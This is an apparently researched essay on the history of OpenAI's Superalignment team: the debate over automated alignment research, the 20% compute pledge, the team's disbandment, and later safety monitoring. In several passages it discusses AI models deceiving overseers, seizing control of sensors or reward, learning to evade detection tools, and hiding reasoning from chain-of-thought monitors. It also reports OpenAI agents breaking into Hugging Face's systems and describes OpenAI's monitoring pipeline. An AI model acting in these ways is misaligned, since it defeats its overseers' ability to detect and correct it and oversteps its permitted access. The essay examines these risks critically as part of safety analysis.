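1. Capability depends on both training compute and better methods. If compute doesn't grow any faster, better methods have to account for all of the acceleration, so they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast.
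2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour. Making it two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which might raise the figure to about 10.

Cotra stressed that this estimate was very uncertain, although Anthropic's staff had informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times. Anthropic redacted most of the underlying evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The published measure also covered only capabilities, so it doesn't show how much alignment research gained.

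The objection looks stronger against OpenAI as a whole than against Leike's team. By September 2026 the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One reason it gave was that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". In 2023 Leike had treated automated research as something that would happen regardless, but OpenAI was now building it on purpose. Pachocki explained that the company directed its research towards AI that improves itself because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. If every leading company reasons like this, the prediction that automated research will come anyway is partly self-fulfilling.

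Pachocki also wrote that greatly accelerating AI research was not necessarily the right choice for researchers collectively. He preferred to combine automated alignment research with slowing down where people lacked confidence in the safety measures. This goes part of the way towards meeting the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's 2023 demand for a binding commitment to abandon capabilities research if OpenAI hadn't solved alignment within four years. Mowshowitz would have welcomed such a commitment too, but he worried that it would give the company another reason to convince itself that it had succeeded.

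### How anyone would know that it worked

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the plan was little better than hoping the AI would figure it out. Lawsen asked him what a post of that length could have said to reassure him. Habryka wanted it to admit that it would be extremely hard to tell whether the team had succeeded, and that AI could become dangerous long before it was useful for safety research. He acknowledged that this was a lot to ask of a short post, because the hard parts of alignment are the ones researchers don't yet know how to describe.

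Leike answered that judging work is easier than doing it. Mowshowitz objected that this isn't always true even in games, because telling who is ahead in a chess game between experts takes almost as much skill as playing it. Leike agreed, but pointed out that anyone who knows the rules can tell who has won.

Alignment research doesn't produce a clear result the way a finished game does. People would need to decide whether to trust a superintelligent system before seeing everything it did, which is more like judging a position in the middle of a game. Mowshowitz added that it doesn't help much if 99% of the work is easy to judge, since a deceptive system would exploit the other 1%.

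Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment work at OpenAI, agreed with most of Leike's main points but described a dilemma about what people should judge. Suppose an AI proposes an unusual experiment. One option is for people to approve it only if they understand beforehand why it is a good idea. This is fairly safe, but they will reject good proposals that depend on something only the AI has learned. As AI improves, the loss grows, and people who use this method fall behind those who don't.

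Overseers could instead let the AI run the experiment and reward it for good results. They wouldn't need to understand its reasoning, but the AI might find that it could get the highest reward by taking control of the sensors, the computers or the reward itself. Christiano thought this made an abrupt takeover more likely. Judging proposals isn't entirely safe either. If it greatly reduces performance, the AI must know things its overseers don't, which may make deception easier.

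Christiano didn't think either problem was serious in 2023. He found it plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before takeover became a significant risk. He also expected developers to mix the two methods and adjust the balance as they learned more. Mowshowitz doubted this because he thought developers would get only one chance once their techniques stopped working.

Leike had never expected his methods, such as recursive reward modelling, to work indefinitely. One known difficulty is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an AI makes a long argument containing a mistake that neither a person nor another AI can find. Leike didn't think this would hinder alignment research for a while. Christiano largely agreed, though he thought going much further would need major new ideas. This is a reasonable defence of aiming for a human-level system first, but people would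 still have to judge that system's proposals for aligning superintelligence, and AI assistance may be weakest there. Newsroom America reported that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's tests.

Researchers also disagreed about what the team could learn from ordinary models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment, asked Leike how he would know if he was failing. Leike said one sign would be how well aligning GPT-5 went. Mowshowitz thought it would be fatal to measure progress on superintelligence this way. Leike replied that if the techniques were ever going to work on an automated researcher, they had to start working on some earlier model. That seems right, but while trouble with GPT-5 would have counted heavily against the techniques, good behaviour would have been weaker evidence for them, because it might not have lasted in a more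 capable model.

Mowshowitz expected that the more precisely developers responded to their tools for finding bad behaviour, the more they would teach models to avoid detection. Leike replied that this depends on how often developers use the tools. If they submit one model a week to the interpretability team and hear only whether it passed, they learn at most one bit a week about how to get past the tools. They can also use a failure to find out what went wrong in training, instead of trying variations until one passes. This is a good reply for a careful laboratory, but a year of weekly results still gives developers up to 52 bits, and those under pressure to release a model may want results more often.

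Evidence from 2026 gives Habryka's concern considerable support. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they may have missed better evidence. Still, safety that depends on limited ability will disappear as models become able to do more of the research.

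OpenAI had similar trouble with its main way of checking how its models generalize, which was to read their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI tried not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training wouldn't directly encourage models to hide anything in it. But Pachocki wrote that the company could rely on the chain of thought less and less. Models increasingly mixed their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI had to supervise. They were also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down.

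Pachocki also reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but it is harder to verify when one of the main checks is getting worse. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

### Alignment as continuing work

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the idea of solving alignment at all, let alone in four years. He argued that engineers had made turbojets, cars and rockets reliable through continuous refinement, not by "solving" safety. In 2023, Cotra strongly agreed that there was no single alignment problem to solve once and for all. Cotra saw the aim as continuing to avoid catastrophe as AI became more powerful, which would take policy as well as engineering because people could still use a perfectly aligned system to do great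 harm.

Unlike LeCun, Cotra thought progress might be too fast to take step by step, so she still wanted people to plan for AI that made all the decisions. Aircraft engineers can learn from a crash and improve the next design, but if a superintelligent system took control, people might no longer be able to do the same. This makes the word "solve" easier to defend, at least for the problems that people must deal with before they build such a system.

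Mowshowitz argued that alignment was a problem for many disciplines, even if most of the work used machine learning. Leike replied that calling it "fundamentally a machine learning problem" in July had been too strong and that he regretted it, though he still thought some of the core difficulties were machine learning problems.

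## The 20% compute promise and the end of the team

As soon as OpenAI announced the compute pledge, researchers argued about whether it showed the company was sincere. Jeffrey Ladish said people often asked whether OpenAI was only paying lip service to safety, and he called such a specific commitment of resources "a strong signal". Oliver Habryka disagreed in an exchange that Mowshowitz collected. Habryka argued that difficulty in steering AI systems was already holding back commercial products, so the spending made short-term business sense even for a company that didn't care about superintelligence.

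Ladish accepted that it would be a weak signal if OpenAI was only relabeling RLHF, but he expected other teams to do the RLHF work. Habryka offered to bet that the team's work would look "pretty immediately economically useful" and that OpenAI would largely limit the team to such work. Ladish thought he would bet on it, but suggested asking Leike first.

Leike said that some of the team's work, such as scalable oversight, would be useful right away, and that the team wasn't trying to avoid this. He said that most of the work, including interpretability and generalization, probably wouldn't be. Habryka was glad to hear this but didn't trust OpenAI's culture enough to take Leike at his word. Mowshowitz liked Leike's answer because he thought it would be perverse to avoid useful work on purpose, but he shared Habryka's worry that once profitable options are available, people choose them whether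 or not they make sense.

The team's published work offers evidence both for and against the idea that OpenAI pressured it to work on profitable topics. CriticGPT could find errors in ChatGPT's training data, while the weak-to-strong experiments had no obvious product. People who criticized OpenAI's treatment of the team complained about a lack of chips, not about commercial pressure.

Geoffrey Miller wrote that OpenAI's safety talk was "just vacuous PR" without a binding commitment to stop capabilities research if the team failed. Mowshowitz thought the announcement already implied something similar, because a company that sets up a team to align superintelligence presumably won't build one until it believes the team has succeeded. But OpenAI wasn't bound to wait. Liron Shapira gave the company credit for voluntarily exposing itself to accusations of missing its own standard. That exposure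 is a good reason to trust a promise if outsiders can tell whether the company has kept it.

### What 20% could mean

A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

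For example, suppose that the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that its total compute grew tenfold by the fourth year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units for alignment over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's total compute, in units | 100 | 215 | 464 | 1,000 | |
| Alignment's share at 20 units a year | 20% | 9.3% | 4.3% | 2% | 80 |
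| Alignment's share at 5 units a year | 5% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 20 |
| Alignment's share at 2 units a year, then 14 | 2% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 20 |

If the promise meant a total of 20 units spread evenly over four years, OpenAI could keep it in the fourth year with 0.5% of its compute. If most of the compute was due at the end, nobody could show before 2027 that OpenAI had broken the promise. The post also didn't disclose how much compute the company had secured, so outsiders couldn't calculate 20% of it.

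Nat McAleese, a member of the team who later worked on CriticGPT, tweeted in a thread that Mowshowitz reproduces that "20% of all of OpenAI's compute" was an enormous number of chips per person. He left out that the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, and by counting chips per person he treated the chips as the team's own. Leike read the pledge more broadly when he spoke to Wiblin, so the team's members seem to have described it differently.

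### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The team depended on the company's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and received far less than 20%. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn.

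All six say the team never got close to 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, which is the right base for the comparison. If they are correct, the team did not get 20 units a year. But their statement would also be true if the team got 5 units a year, or 2, so it doesn't rule out the other readings. The refusals are more telling, because a company that meant to give the team a large amount of compute had little reason to keep turning down its requests, unless it was saving nearly all of the compute for later.

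The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to judge how much each of them knew. They had good reason to withhold their names, since they feared losing their jobs or equity. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements that let it take back vested equity from anyone who criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about this provision and that the company had never used it. Leike wrote under his own name after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that the research was getting harder to do.

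Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start. If the five are right, OpenAI may have made the promise in good faith and then neglected it once Sutskever had lost his influence. If the shortage existed from the start, the company was already failing to support the team while Sutskever, its co-leader, was chief scientist and a board member. Both accounts could be partly true, because a shortage that began in July could have worsened in November.

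In April 2026 Tech Brew, summarizing a *New Yorker* investigation, reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

This is far from a fifth, but OpenAI promised a fixed amount of compute, so the team's share of the company's total can't by itself show whether OpenAI was behind. In the example, spreading the pledge evenly would give the team 5 units a year. When the company has 100 units, 2% is only 2 units. When it has 250, 2% is 5 units, and when it has 1,000, 2% is 20 units, the whole four-year pledge in one year. The team existed for only about ten months. For 1% to 2% to be worth 5 units a year over that time, OpenAI's compute would have had to average 2.5 to 5 times what it had secured in July 2023.

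Other details make the figure look worse for OpenAI. The pledge covered chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, so 1% of the chips in use in 2023 would have been less than 1% of secured compute. If the figure counts chips rather than computing power, old hardware makes the team's share smaller still. The team therefore probably received well under an even share, but OpenAI could still say it had planned to provide most of the compute later.

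### How the team ended

Sutskever stopped leading the team long before he left the company. In the autumn of 2023, he wrote a report for other members of OpenAI's board. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing AGI safely, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a local news site that covered Sutskever's later court testimony. The board relied partly on this report when it voted 4–0 to fire Altman that November. Hundreds of employees said they would leave for Microsoft, and five days later the board, including Sutskever, voted to bring Altman back. Sutskever testified that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

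He then left the board and never returned to work, though he remained an employee until May 2024. Some outlets reported that he was still co-leading the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said that after Thanksgiving he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it. They also thought he was the only person on the team with enough standing in the company to win arguments over compute.

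*Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Metz, 2024) reported on 14 May 2024 that Sutskever was leaving. Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May, he wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months. OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team, more than three years before the four-year deadline, and would give them other positions in the company.

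Sutskever has given a different reason for leaving. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he "had a big new vision", which led to his company Safe Superintelligence, according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He also described a loss of trust inside OpenAI. Leike's resignation is therefore much better evidence about the team's working conditions than Sutskever's.

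Kahn counted at least six more safety researchers from various teams who had left in recent months. One of them, the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). This was one former employee's estimate, and he had quit because he no longer trusted the company's leaders, but the departures Kahn counted give it some support.

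Later that year, OpenAI closed a team with a related purpose, AGI Readiness, which studied the risks of AGI, especially the danger that a few companies would control most of the technology. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 that she learned of the decision at the end of 2024. She could have looked for another position at OpenAI, but she left because she saw none that would let her continue this work. Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony also dates the end of Superalignment to late 2024, but Kahn reported that team's end within days, so May is much more likely to be correct.

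### OpenAI's defence

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and wrote that the company had to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn describes their approach as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and thought empirical understanding could guide their next steps.

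Leike also believed in testing techniques on current models, so he and his former employers agreed on part of this. But OpenAI had set up his team for models that people can't reliably supervise, and a feedback loop helps only while someone can recognize bad behaviour.

OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research organization, and there was a case for doing so. Several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping them in a separate team might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it can create an "us-versus-them dynamic". Combining the teams also fits the 2023 post, in which Leike and Sutskever expected many teams to contribute. The separate team hadn't been able to secure much compute either.

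But spreading alignment researchers across other groups makes it harder to see how much alignment work a company is doing. A separate team has its own staff and budget, and its leader can resign and say publicly that it lacked compute. Without one, somebody has to decide which part of each group's compute counts as alignment. The Information also noted that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI had just created a Safety and Security Committee to advise its board, but the committee consisted of Altman and three other members of that same eight-person board.

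That summer several senators asked OpenAI in a letter (US Senate, 2024) whether it planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to "research on AI safety". OpenAI replied that it still upheld the commitment and had always intended it for safety efforts across the company rather than for one team. On 1 August 2024 Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating "at least 20%" of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", NDTV reported.

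OpenAI could reasonably argue that it never promised all of the compute to one team. But the 2023 pledge was for aligning superintelligence, and the announcement treated misuse, disinformation and the safety of ChatGPT as separate work. "Safety efforts" could cover all of these. The senators had used the broader term themselves, which made it easier for OpenAI to say yes. Altman also didn't specify in his post whether he meant 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 or 20% of all the company's compute, which would be a much larger promise.

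### Alignment work after the team

OpenAI continued to do alignment research. By August 2026, according to Forkast, Mia Glaese was a vice president of research who also led safety and alignment.

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission. At the trial in May 2026, Zico Kolter, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* lists safety systems, preparedness, model policy and investigations among their teams. Kolter said that in his experience OpenAI had not put profit before safety, but he joined the board in August 2024, after the Superalignment team had been asking for chips. The safeguards he described, such as safety training and monitoring models after release, are also mostly for systems that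 already exist.

When the *New Yorker* asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew. The reply doesn't show that nobody at OpenAI was doing such research, but in 2023 the company had given this work a name, two well-known leaders and a public deadline.

Sutskever testified in the trial of Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026. He said the Superalignment team had been looking for technical ways to keep "unbelievably powerful AI" controlled and safe, and called this "the most important work for the long term", Piedmont Exedra reported. He had helped found the team, so he had reason to think highly of it, but he still held that view two years after leaving. The trial didn't settle whether OpenAI had neglected safety, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and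 the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims.

The 20% figure came up again in August 2026 for an unrelated reason. OpenAI had paused some of its training and expanded its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covered. Constantin reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) that OpenAI would not charge customers for the monitoring.

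The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it generates. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

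This 20% is a share of the inference that OpenAI monitors, not of all its compute. If the company had 1,000 units of compute and monitored 300 units of inference, the 20% would come to 60 units, or 6% of the total. That would still be three times the 20 units in the example above.

The monitoring would count towards the promise as Altman described it in 2024, but probably not as OpenAI made it in 2023. The Superalignment team did plan to look for signs of trouble inside models, but it was supposed to develop methods that would work on superintelligence. Most of the spending on monitoring goes towards running detectors on today's models. In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research", but it didn't say how much compute that research received.
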